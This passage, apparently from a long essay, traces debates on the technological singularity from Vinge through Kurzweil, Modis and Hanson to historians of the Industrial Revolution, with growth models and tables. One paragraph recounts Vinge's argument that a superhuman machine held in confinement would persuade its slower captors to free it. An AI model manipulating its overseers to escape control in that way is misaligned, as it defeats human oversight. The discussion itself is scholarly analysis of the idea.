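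The forecast about values works only if the creators succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom said they would fail only if they made a serious mistake. Yudkowsky, another of the thirteen, thought such mistakes would be hard to avoid. In his view, a machine with the imposed goal of serving humans might come to count robots as humans. If he was right, we can predict little about the machine's values from what its creators want. The forecast about space is more reliable because having more matter and energy would make a great many different goals easier to achieve, but it would fail for a machine whose goals concerned only the Earth.

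Bostrom conceded that it might be very hard to calculate which arrangement of matter would best realise a given value, and that even someone who knew the answer might have no idea what it would be like to live in that world.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, asked what "unpredictable" means. He argued that to predict something is to give some outcomes a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Clinton would beat Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to say that we could not make such predictions about a world with superintelligence.

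Nielsen suggested starting with what no machine could do. If relativity is correct, a superintelligence cannot send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have also proved that no computer, not even a quantum one, can solve certain problems efficiently. People can therefore keep discovering limits on a superintelligence before one exists. Nielsen was much less sure about social, political and economic institutions, which are hard enough to forecast in our own society. Anyone comparing our society with one that has a superintelligence would most want to know about these institutions.

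Vinge accepted that some clear goals would remain unattainable. He recalled having once suggested, perhaps through a character in a story, that after the singularity any goal might be attainable if people could state it and objectively measure success. He made this bold forecast even though he thought the period was unknowable.

In his own comment, Hanson criticized another of Vinge's animal comparisons, in which people would understand their successors no better than goldfish understand us. The comparison assumes that no creature can understand others far more intelligent than itself. Hanson thought that understanding instead depends on crossing a threshold, the ability to think abstractly. Goldfish lack this ability, but people have it, along with language that can describe many kinds of mind, including minds more capable than their own. A group can also understand things that none of its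 members does. He thought our view of the future has no sharp limit but "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

On this view the existing sciences of mind and society would still apply. In Hanson's example from economics, a mind that calculates faster makes some kinds of production cheaper, and a single fall in costs raises output once without permanently speeding up growth. Whether or not that is right about AI, it is a definite prediction from an old theory. His wage example similarly uses ordinary economics to predict when the older wage model would fail, so the theory can still work when a model based on it breaks down.

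However, economics assumes separate agents with their own interests and limited resources. Vinge's minds, which merge and divide, would fit these assumptions badly. Yudkowsky went further and questioned whether there would be conflicting goals, limited resources or even more than one agent. Understanding something in general terms also often doesn't help to forecast it. Economists understand recessions quite well in this way but still fail to predict most of them.

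Damien Sullivan, a participant who agreed with Hanson, compared the gap between a person and a greater mind to that between two computers with different amounts of memory. He believed that a broad-minded person could understand anything such a mind did, given enough time and data. That would be a good answer to the claim that people could not explain what the mind did, but it is a poor answer to the claim that they could not predict it, because someone who needs centuries to follow a plan will understand it only after it has happened.

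### Whether the change would be sudden

The philosopher Max More had no doubt that machines would reach the human level, but he saw no reason why superintelligence should follow at once. He argued that human researchers already had human-level intelligence and had not yet produced anything smarter. Thinking faster would not make experiments finish sooner, and a superintelligence would also need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Companies had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with gradual effects even if superintelligence appeared suddenly.

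If More was right, prediction would also be easier, because forecasters could watch the change and correct their forecasts as it went on. Vinge still expected a very fast transition, but he hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a mathematical objection: "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". The hyperbolic equation dx/dt = 0.1x², starting from x = 1, reaches infinity at year 10. Suppose that some resistance grows with the cube of x, so that

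dx/dt = 0.1x² − 0.001x³.

Growth now stops when the two terms are equal, which happens at x = 100.

| Year | Without resistance | With resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| 8 | 5.00 | 4.64 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | no value | 27.6 |
| 11 | – | 99.8 |

Benford was right that the infinity disappears, but in this example x still rises from about 8 to almost 100 in two years, after taking nine years to get from 1 to 8. An observer at year 9 would find it very hard to tell the two curves apart. Vinge had no objection to losing the infinity, since he had never claimed one and his argument needs only an abrupt change. How abrupt the change is depends on the strength of the resistance. If the coefficient were 0.05 instead of 0.001, x would never get past 2. More in effect argued that the resistance is strong, which no equation can settle.

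Two commentators looked at why people find the idea of a singularity attractive. The novelist David Brin placed it in a long line of hopes that knowledge would lift people out of their condition, along with Marxism, eugenics and the nuclear power of the 1950s. He still thought a singularity very likely, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading and the alternative was "too awful to accept". That is a reason to want a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one will come. Vinge gave a similar warning about his own sympathy with Yudkowsky, who had argued that the singularity was both good and practically unavoidable. Vinge pointed out that many successful ideologies have combined those two claims, whether or not they were true.

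Alexander Chislenko, another list member, observed that people tend to get excited about whichever quantity is about to peak. He said they had plotted population, then energy, then expansion into space, and were now plotting computing power. The history of von Foerster's formula supports him. Vinge agreed that people do this but thought computing was a special case, because powerful computers are a plausible means of creating superhuman intelligence. His defence is reasonable and, like Good's argument, could still hold if the trend ended.

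### How far Vinge retreated

In his replies Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is a much weaker claim than that such progress would be unknowable. He told Hanson that he had no decisive argument for the stronger claim, although his intuition still favoured it, and that he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On that view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be hardly deeper than a person's but draw on far better unconscious processes. Such a mind would resemble somebody with extraordinary intuition, which we can imagine quite easily.

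In *Singularity*, a post of 7 September, Hanson (1998) wrote that he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". But nine days later, in the posts of Finney and colleagues, he complained that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. The complaint was fair, since almost anyone who expects superhuman intelligence can accept the weaker claim. That claim is also very hard to test because it leaves open how much less understandable progress would become.

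Vinge defended his position more firmly on the question of identity. Michael Lorrey, another participant, had suggested that the singularity is only a horizon that recedes as people become more intelligent, so nobody ever reaches it. Vinge agreed that somebody who became superhuman might well see it that way. He preferred "singularity" because "horizon" implies that the same traveller arrives on the other side. A child develops from an embryo of a few cells and in some sense includes it, but he thought the change was too great to describe as an embryo moving towards its horizon.

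Vinge kept the stronger language in a later talk, which Brand summarised for the Long Now Foundation in *Non-Singularity scenarios*. He still expected a change so profound that what came after it was unknowable.

### Yampolskiy's proof and the chess engine

Where Vinge had relied on intuition, Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offered a proof. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, cites Bostrom's and Nielsen's comments as examples of disagreement with Vinge. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. His argument for superintelligence has the same form as Yudkowsky's point about Deep Blue:

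1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The contradiction arises only if the person predicts every decision correctly. Someone who predicted 999 of every thousand decisions could still be the less intelligent of the two, if the extra intelligence mattered in the remaining one. The third step also assumes that the person works without help. A beginner can predict every move of a deterministic chess program by running an exact copy of it, without getting any better at chess. Predicting a superintelligence this way would offer little reassurance, because it would require switching on a copy of the superintelligence.

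The proof does not rule out predicting the final result of a system's actions. In chess, for example, a beginner playing a strong engine usually cannot predict its next move but can be almost certain of losing. Yampolskiy likewise observes that the developers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero did not know which moves their programs would choose, and could predict only that the programs would try to win. Some AI safety researchers call this "Vingean uncertainty": as a system becomes more intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final result.

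Vinge had already reasoned like this in 1993, when he argued that nobody could safely keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners in their own homes, with masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. He had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually think of some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. He predicted the escape without knowing what the advice would be.

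The beginner's forecast depends on three conditions that might not hold after a singularity. First, the beginner has to know the engine's goal, because an equally strong engine built to lose would produce the opposite result. Second, the opponent has to be weaker. The beginner can't predict the winner of a game between two engines of similar strength, and a world of several competing superintelligences might be just as hard to predict. Third, the rules have to be fixed and known, as they are in chess. People know the rules of the wider world only in part, and a more intelligent agent may find options that nobody had thought of.

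That last problem is more serious in some subjects than in others, and Yampolskiy reports arguments on both sides. Chemists understand their field well enough to say that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold by an ordinary chemical reaction. But human psychology has many unexplored possibilities, so a superintelligence might find ways to influence people that would never occur to us. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple computational systems. Nobody can predict exactly what these systems will do without running them step by step, but a coarser description that ignores small details can sometimes predict their large-scale behaviour.

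Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict superintelligence better than chance, but he still concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI permanently impossible and that the most we can hope for is safer AI. His proof does not establish this, because it concerns specific actions, whereas a guarantee of safety might concern results. According to one of the works he quotes, designers may be able to foresee the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design, even if they cannot foresee what it will do at each step. The proof does not address whether anyone can do that in practice.

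Vinge's claim therefore holds only for details. People living before a singularity could not describe the inventions, institutions or daily life of the society after it. They could name some things that society would be unable to do, and if they knew the aims of whoever dominated it, they could make a reasonable guess at its general direction.

The inability to predict details is also not new, since nobody in the tenth century could have described the twentieth. For the novelists Vinge described, the limit of prediction had moved from millions of years ahead to a few decades. But a tenth-century forecaster could still have got some things right by assuming that people would go on eating, trading, quarrelling and bringing up children. That kind of forecast works because the later society consists of the same kind of being. If Vinge was right about identity, forecasters today would no longer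 be able to assume this, and it is the most dependable assumption they have.

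## Kurzweil's smooth curve and Hanson's series of jumps, 1999 to 2024

Vinge thought that people could see very little beyond the singularity. Ray Kurzweil and Robin Hanson both thought that people could see much more by studying past growth. Kurzweil saw a single trend that has accelerated since life began, while Hanson saw long periods of steady growth separated by sudden jumps.

### The law of accelerating returns

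Vinge's singularity was about minds greater than ours. According to *The Technium*, a blog by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil took over the metaphor and applied it to a broad range of technologies. He introduced his "law of accelerating returns" in the book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, explains it in three steps:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process, whether biological or technological, supplies better tools for making the next stage, so progress speeds up.
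2. As a technology becomes better value, people invest more in it, which speeds it up further.
3. Any one method of solving a problem follows an S-curve: it improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. When one method nears its limit another takes over, so the overall trend keeps rising.

Kurzweil's main evidence came from computing. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. That number doubled every three years before 1950, every two years by the 1960s and about every year by 2001, so it had grown faster than exponentially. The machines used five successive methods: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, which describes only the fifth method, to end by 2019, and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

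In his mathematical model, the computing power that a fixed sum buys is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge in turn grows in proportion to the computing in use. If spending on computers stays constant, then

dW/dt = kW,

which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending itself grows exponentially at a rate g, then

dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W,

and the percentage growth rate of W also rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls this "double exponential" growth. (The formula he prints at the end of his derivation has t² in the exponent, which is slower, but the equation he starts from does give a double exponential.) A double exponential stays finite at every date, so the law contains no mathematical singularity.

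Kurzweil's best-known claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. His figure follows if each decade counts at its final rate. The first decade then contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. Either way, the twenty-first century contains about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth.

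This claim assumes a common scale, so Kurzweil cannot also hold that the singularity makes all measurement impossible. His scale may not mean anything, though, since he gives no unit of progress that others could count.

The historian Bess argues in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if we take it literally. Kurzweil had said, for example in *Reinventing humanity*, that people would make 20 years of progress in the 14 years to 2014 and another 20 in the next seven. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But this absurdity comes from Kurzweil's loose summary, not from his law, under which the rate of progress doubles every decade. Under that law, the first 20 years of progress take 12.5 years, and the next three sets of 20 take 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4. These intervals shrink too slowly to add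 up to a finite total, so there is no date at which progress becomes infinite.

### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil also charted milestones from the origin of life to the computer. For each one, he plotted how long ago it happened and how long the next one took to arrive. The table uses some dates from a list that Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, compiled and Kurzweil used. Modis counted back from 2000.

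| Milestone | Years ago | Years until the next | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complex cells | 2.1 billion | 1.1 billion | 52% |
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| Modern humans | 106,000 | 70,000 | 66% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Renaissance | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |
| Modern physics, cars, aircraft | 100 | 50 | 50% |

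In these examples the gap is always between a half and two-thirds of the age, over a range from two billion years to a century. If every gap is proportional to the time left before some end date, the rate of milestones grows hyperbolically rather than exponentially and becomes infinite at that date. Kurzweil's chart therefore shows a different kind of growth from the one his law describes. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give hyperbolic fits with end dates of 2029 for Modis's list and 2027 for a similar one by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov.

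The pattern may also come from the people who made the lists. One entry in Modis's list covers the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which appeared over about 200 million years, while three entries cover the twentieth century. If somebody grouped electricity, the transistor and the internet as one milestone, the last two gaps would disappear. A scholar drawing up such a list in 1500 might well have found that the milestones crowded towards 1500. Modis drew on thirteen sets of milestones from different sources, which evens out the preferences of individual authors but does not remove a bias they share from living at about the same time.

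### An exponential curve has no special point

Kurzweil writes that exponential growth is hard to notice at first but turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". An exponential curve has no knee. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, for example, its curve might only appear to bend upwards where it reaches 5 percent of the graph's height.

| Top of the graph | Apparent bend | Curve reaches the top |
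|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | year 5.6 | year 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | year 15.6 | year 19.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | year 25.6 | year 29.9 |

The bend always comes about 4.3 years before the curve leaves the graph. A graph drawn up to the present will therefore show a bend that has only just happened, and redrawing it ten years later will move the bend ten years later too. Modis (2012) makes this objection in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, and adds that the curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A double exponential still curves upwards on that scale, but smoothly.

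Kurzweil nevertheless gave dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, by 2029. He set the singularity for 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing. The curve does not determine that multiple. If he had chosen a thousand, a quantity that doubles every year would have reached the threshold 20 years sooner. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025) criticises the later book for neglecting the ethical and social dilemmas that such changes would bring.

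Kurzweil conceded that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates stay finite. In his account, people without enhancements would still perceive a rupture, because they think at a fixed speed and a technology that keeps accelerating must eventually outrun them. This argument is reasonable, since a smooth curve can still cross a fixed limit. But Kurzweil also expected people to merge with their machines and speed up with them, so only those who did not merge would experience a rupture.

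Kurzweil was also more confident than Vinge about prediction. He believed people can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, and he made many. The break he described was mainly in identity, and even that was partial. He expected most intelligence to become nonbiological, but insisted that "our civilization will remain human".

### Modis's S-curve

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same milestones. He treated them as equally important, so shorter gaps between them meant faster growth in complexity. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the data and kept the logistic, partly because it fitted better and partly on grounds of "common sense". According to this curve, the rate of change had already peaked.

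A quantity x grows logistically when its growth depends both on its present size and on the room left below a ceiling M:

dx/dt = ax(1 − x/M).

While x is small, the bracket is close to 1, so growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest when x is half the ceiling, and then slows. Modis calculated that the two curves differ by 15 percent when x reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, the point at which he thought nobody could still confuse them. A process at that point can grow only about sevenfold more. He found a plausible "knee" in American oil production, Moore's law and world population at between 7 and 13 percent of the ceiling. He concluded that no trend of this kind had enough growth left to produce a singularity by the middle of the century.

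That conclusion is circular. If data still look exponential, the process is below roughly 13 percent of its ceiling, but it might be at 10 percent or at a millionth of 1 percent. In Modis's own population figures, for example, a logistic curve fitted to the twentieth century levels off below 10 billion people. One fitted to the past 2,000 years has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, to which he attached an uncertainty of up to 75 percent either way.

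Some of Modis's other ceilings have already proved too low. He wrote that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, but it has since passed 90 percent. He also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before levelling off in the 2020s. Intel's largest chip at the time had about 3 billion, and by 2021 Apple was selling one with 57 billion. He had allowed for a new wave of internet growth after a lull of about ten years. This keeps the general shape of his argument intact, but a ceiling is little guide to long-run growth if another S-curve can start on top of it.

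Modis and Kurzweil agree that one S-curve can follow another. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) expects slow periods between the curves, when things regroup. He also argues that a series of small S-curves is itself part of a larger one, which eventually levels off too. On this view, the waves get longer up to the middle of the larger curve and shorter after it. Products that replace each other three times as fast as they used to would then be a sign that the underlying technology is about 87 percent exhausted, whereas Kurzweil would read the same shortening as acceleration.

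The two can be tested directly against the milestones. Twenty years after his first forecast, Modis reported that none of the new milestones an exponential trend would have produced in 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. In 2012 he had calculated that the exponential trend would bring more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century, which did not happen. Modis (2024) still expected the next two milestones around 2033 and 2078.

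This evidence counts against an exponential curve, but the test depends on what someone counts as a milestone. An opponent could include the smartphone of 2007, the gene-editing method of 2012 and the neural-network design of 2017 that led to today's language models. Modis (2026) now ends his series of milestones with artificial intelligence and still finds that their timing fits a logistic process whose growth is about to slow.

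In a reply that the editors printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil said that most of the examples were irrelevant. He said the law covers only the capacity and price-performance of information technology, and had never covered economic output, car accidents or numbers of internet users. He added that calculations per second per dollar had risen for over a century without slowing, and that physics allowed a further improvement of trillions of times.

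The reply is fair about car accidents, but it concedes much of Kurzweil's earlier claim. In 2001 he had written that the law applies "to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process", and his claim of 20,000 years of progress is about society. If the law covers only information technology, he needs a separate argument that the rest of society changes at the same speed. Vinge, who also commented on the chapter, did not rely on the trend continuing for ever. He thought the critical question was how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress would reach that level.

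### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson used a quantity that economists already measure, the total value of everything the world produces in a year. For times before modern statistics, he relied mainly on estimates that the economic historian Brad DeLong derived from population figures. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fits several formulas to 54 estimates of world production, from two million BC to AD 2000. A hyperbola misses the data by 10 percent on average and reaches infinity in 2004. A formula that joins three exponential "growth modes" misses by only 1.7 percent, partly because it has more numbers to adjust.

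The economy doubles at a roughly steady pace in each mode, until a faster way of growing takes over. Hanson gave rounded figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). The last two rows apply his jumps to the present doubling time.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |
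| Next mode, smaller jump | 15 ÷ 60 = 0.25 years, or 3 months | 60 times |
| Next mode, larger jump | 15 ÷ 250 = 0.06 years, or 3 weeks | 250 times |

An economy grows 16-fold in a year if it doubles every three months, and about 100,000-fold if it doubles every three weeks. Hanson wrote that the next doubling time would be between a week and a month. That range follows from a starting point of about six years, the doubling time for industry in his 2000 model, but not from one of 15 years. The model treats the world as still partway through a slow transition to the industrial mode, so growth has not yet reached full speed.

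Hanson thought only an innovation that affected nearly everything could cause such a jump. Manufacturing, farming and energy are each too small a part of a rich economy, whereas wages make up about two-thirds of all income. Machines that could do most human mental work would remove the shortage of labour, because factories can produce machines much faster than parents can raise and educate children. He expected this to happen through computer copies of human brains. His argument does not require the machines to become more intelligent than people.

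If Hanson is right, people can compare a society after the singularity with earlier ones. He also calls the beginnings of farming and of industry "singularities", so the coming one would be the next in a series, and all of them can be placed on the same scale of output and doubling time. A growth model fitted to the farming era would have stopped explaining growth after 1800, but a model that includes jumps covers both eras. Hanson also compares how strange the changes would seem, writing that our economy would stupefy a Roman merchant as much as Rome's would have confounded a caveman.

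### What two jumps can support

The forecast rests on two jumps, which is very little evidence. Hanson assumes that all jumps come from the same unchanging distribution. Even if he is right, the third jump is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, so it has only a one-in-three chance of falling between 60 and 250. There might also be a trend. The second jump was about a quarter the size of the first, and if the third is a quarter the size of the second, the economy will double about once a year. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* observes that the size of the next jump is the key guess.

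The number of jumps is uncertain. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, which missed the data by 1.8 percent, almost as little as the three-mode model. In that version, farming gave way to industry in two smaller steps, and the next doubling time could be anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. His published estimates varied accordingly. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) gave a range from one month to four years. In the May 2000 paper he preferred 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and in a later abstract he wrote that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

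A forecaster using this method in 1700 would have known about only one jump, a 250-fold speedup in growth. Dividing farming's doubling time of 900 years by 250 would have given a new doubling time of 3.6 years. The actual figure was 15 years, so the prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about four, but far better than a forecast of no change. The method does worse on timing. Foraging had lasted about nine doublings, and nine doublings of farming, counted from around 4900 BC, would have put the start of industry at about AD 3200.

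Hanson instead tested whether his models could predict growth in the 20th century using only data up to 1900. The four-exponential model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the three-mode model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. However, industrial growth was already under way in 1900, so the test shows that the formulas can extend a transition that has begun, but not that they can predict a new one. Hanson thought it would be foolish either to ignore the patterns or to confidently expect them to continue.

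### Mechanisms, symptoms and doubtful data

Hanson's modes describe how fast the economy grew but don't explain in detail why. The economist Michael Kremer had proposed a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Each person has some chance of inventing something, and everybody can use an invention once it exists. More people therefore produce more inventions, better technology feeds more people, and the population's percentage growth rate rises with its size. This gives the same kind of hyperbola as the population formula of 1960. Kremer compared it with population estimates going back a million years. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated after the last ice age. As the theory predicts, by 1500 the largest connected area, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania.

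The mechanism weakened when richer parents began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer led to extra inventors. AI might restore the link, since a company can spend its earnings on more machines that do the work of people. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, from the American grant-making foundation Coefficient Giving, describes a loop in which capital produces output and output pays for more capital. Growth models usually predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour very effectively.

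The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* replies that the results of such models depend on small differences in one exponent. If capital K grows at a rate proportional to K^α, any α above 1 makes K infinite in finite time, while any α below 1 makes its percentage growth rate fall. This is a good objection to predictions of infinite growth but a weaker one to predictions of very fast growth. If capital starts by growing 10 percent a year and α is 0.95, it is still growing about 7 percent a year after it has multiplied a thousandfold.

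David Roodman (2020), in an essay for the same foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, added chance to the hyperbolic model, so it produces many possible histories instead of one curve. When he fitted it to world output since 10,000 BC, the median date for infinite output was 2047, though he did not expect output to become infinite. He acknowledged that innovation seems to be getting more expensive, but noted that earlier slowdowns had ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment.

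The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel criticised the data behind such models in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Estimates of ancient population are largely guesswork. Without them, there is little sign that growth accelerated steadily before the Industrial Revolution, and most of the support for a hyperbola comes from one speed-up in the last few centuries. A single transition would explain that speed-up equally well.

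Garfinkel's criticism also weakens Hanson's first jump. The foraging figure is based on the assumption that the population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million in two million years. These two end points give an average rate but are not evidence that growth was steady in between. If the population started at 100,000, the doubling time would be about 375,000 years and the jump to farming would be more than 400-fold.

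In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus avoided the ancient figures by looking for signs of a singularity in the modern economy. In his model, better computers bring a singularity only if information and machines can readily replace other inputs. Productivity should then grow faster and faster, and the owners of capital should receive a rising share of income. He found that productivity growth was not accelerating and that capital's share was rising only slowly, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate the present generation of AI systems, so they cannot settle the question now, but anyone can repeat the tests with newer figures.

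### Dates that move with the data

A fitted date for the singularity is much less stable than it looks. The table lists the date at which each formula reaches infinity.

| Formula fitted to | Data end | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| World population (1960 article) | 1958 | 2026 |
| World population (Bellina and colleagues) | 2020 | 2084 |
| World output (Hanson) | 2000 | 2004 |
| World output (Bellina and colleagues) | 2018 | 2048 |
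| Modis's milestones (Bellina and colleagues) | 1990s | 2058 |
| Panov's milestones (Bellina and colleagues) | about 1990 | 2016 |

A curve fitted to population data up to 1958 predicted infinite population 68 years later, in 2026, while one fitted to data up to 2020 predicted it 64 years later, in 2084. The predicted date therefore moved 58 years later with 62 more years of data, though some of that change may come from the fits' different starting years. Bellina and colleagues give their population date an error of about seven months either way, but that error measures only how tightly the data fix the curve if growth really is hyperbolic.

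The milestone date is even less reliable. Modis counted the ages in his list back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues count them back from 2020, which puts the structure of DNA in 1970 and the internet in 2015. Correcting this would move the date from 2058 to about 2038. They also cite the 1960 article's figures for Charlemagne and Napoleon, but misread each man's error as the time he would have thought was left. Their own fits are better evidence that the predicted date shifts.

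Bellina and colleagues argue that the infinity appears only because the formula treats time as continuous, whereas real milestones arrive one at a time. When they step from one milestone to the next, they get new ones in 2045 and 2065, on either side of the supposed singularity. But each gap in this procedure is about two-thirds of the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total, and infinitely many milestones would arrive before about 2103. A calculation with fixed steps, such as one year, would never reach infinity.

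The Russian scholar Korotayev accepts that simple formulas describe the past acceleration very well. Unlike Kurzweil, he thinks the date at which they reach infinity more probably marks an inflexion point, after which the pace of change will gradually fall. Population growth did slow down, though decades before that date. Bellina and colleagues object that the formulas support neither reading, because they include nothing that could cause a slowdown or a transformation.

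### One culmination or one more transition

*A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, leaves open whether modern growth came from continuous acceleration or from a new growth mode. If growth accelerates continuously, its percentage rate should keep rising, whereas if it comes in modes, the rate should stay level for long periods between transitions. Hanson found that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, despite enormous technical change, which fits growth modes better. The ancient record is too poor to show whether growth was equally steady in the farming era.

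Kurzweil and Hanson also put the break in different places. Kurzweil's curve has no break, so he must place it in the limits of the people observing the curve, and he treats the singularity as the culmination of everything since the first cell. Hanson finds real breaks in the curve, but at least two of them have already happened. Foragers and medieval farmers could not have foreseen those transitions, but later economists measured and partly explained them. Hanson compares output, though, which would not show whether its producers were still people. A world of copied brains might fit his series and still be a break in identity that neither farming nor industry caused.

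Hanson's series may have few jumps left. He calculated that even a slow new growth mode, doubling every two years, would last only forty years if it ran through twenty doublings. At three weeks per doubling, it would last about 14 months. He also thought growth would very likely reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

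## Historians on whether such a break has happened before, 2010 to 2025

Hanson called the start of industry a "singularity" because economic growth jumped. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Shalizi (2010) went further, arguing that the singularity people expect has already happened, that we call it the Industrial Revolution or "the long nineteenth century", and that it was over by the end of 1918. In physics, an event's past light-cone is everything that could have influenced it, so the title places the singularity among the causes of the present world.

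Shalizi's very short post lists six features that people expect of a singularity, with "Check" after each. He calls the idea a "semi-crank pet notion" and offers hardly any evidence for it, but examples are easy to find. Of those in the table, only markets and bureaucracies are his.

| Expected feature | Example from the long nineteenth century |
|---|---|
| Technology grows exponentially, and even geniuses fail to extrapolate it | In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons expected dearer coal to end Britain's rapid growth, and did not foresee how far oil would replace it |
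| Ecology, mentality and social organisation change profoundly | By 1851 about half the people of England and Wales lived in towns |
| Age-old limits of space and time disappear | From 1866 a telegraph message could cross the Atlantic in minutes, while a letter took more than a week |
| People embrace a fusion of humanity and machines | Before the First World War, the Italian Futurists celebrated the union of people and engines |
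| Vast, inhuman systems process information and exercise control | Markets and modern bureaucracies |
| These systems keep expanding | By 1914 world markets and European empires reached almost every inhabited region |

The fusion with machines on Shalizi's list was mostly a figure of speech, since mill workers kept pace with looms all day but were not physically joined to them. His comparison with markets and bureaucracies is more interesting. He thinks they treat people as expendable, including the people whose minds and bodies make them up, but he concedes that they "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". A market can coordinate millions of people, but it cannot design a better market without them. Shalizi's list differs from Good's and Vinge's accounts because it leaves out superintelligence, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity.

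If Shalizi is nevertheless right, a society can go through a singularity and historians can still compare it with its past. The Industrial Revolution made prediction unreliable, as Jevons's forecast illustrates, and at least one important explanation stopped applying. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to grow until it has consumed any extra food, which keeps most people poor. Morris (2010) observes in *Social Development* that new transport, food processing and fertilisers began to free people from this limit within Malthus's own lifetime. Historians now use his model for the centuries before 1800 and a different one for the period after, but they still routinely compare wages, diets and life expectancy in 1700 and 1900.

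A futurist can reply that people in 1700 and 2000 had the same kind of mind. Ian Morris, a historian at Stanford, said in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that the human brain has not changed dramatically in form for a couple of hundred thousand years. A historian can understand a weaver's fear of losing work because the historian could feel it too. Beings with different minds might not understand us in that way.

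This argument is a good reason not to treat the Industrial Revolution as a full precedent. But it makes the whole claim depend on a break in identity, and it concerns sympathy more than comparison. Biologists compare the diets and lifespans of wolves and dogs without sharing the minds of either. Our successors could compare their societies with ours in the same way, and they would also have our written records.

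The economic historian Brad DeLong takes up Shalizi's idea but gives it different dates. He argues that the years from 1750 to 1870 opened up the possibilities, and those from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns the human world is likely to grow into. Even in the oldest professions, he writes, working life has become almost unrecognisable. His longer period fits the measured growth much better than Shalizi's, which ends in 1918.

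### Morris's index of social development

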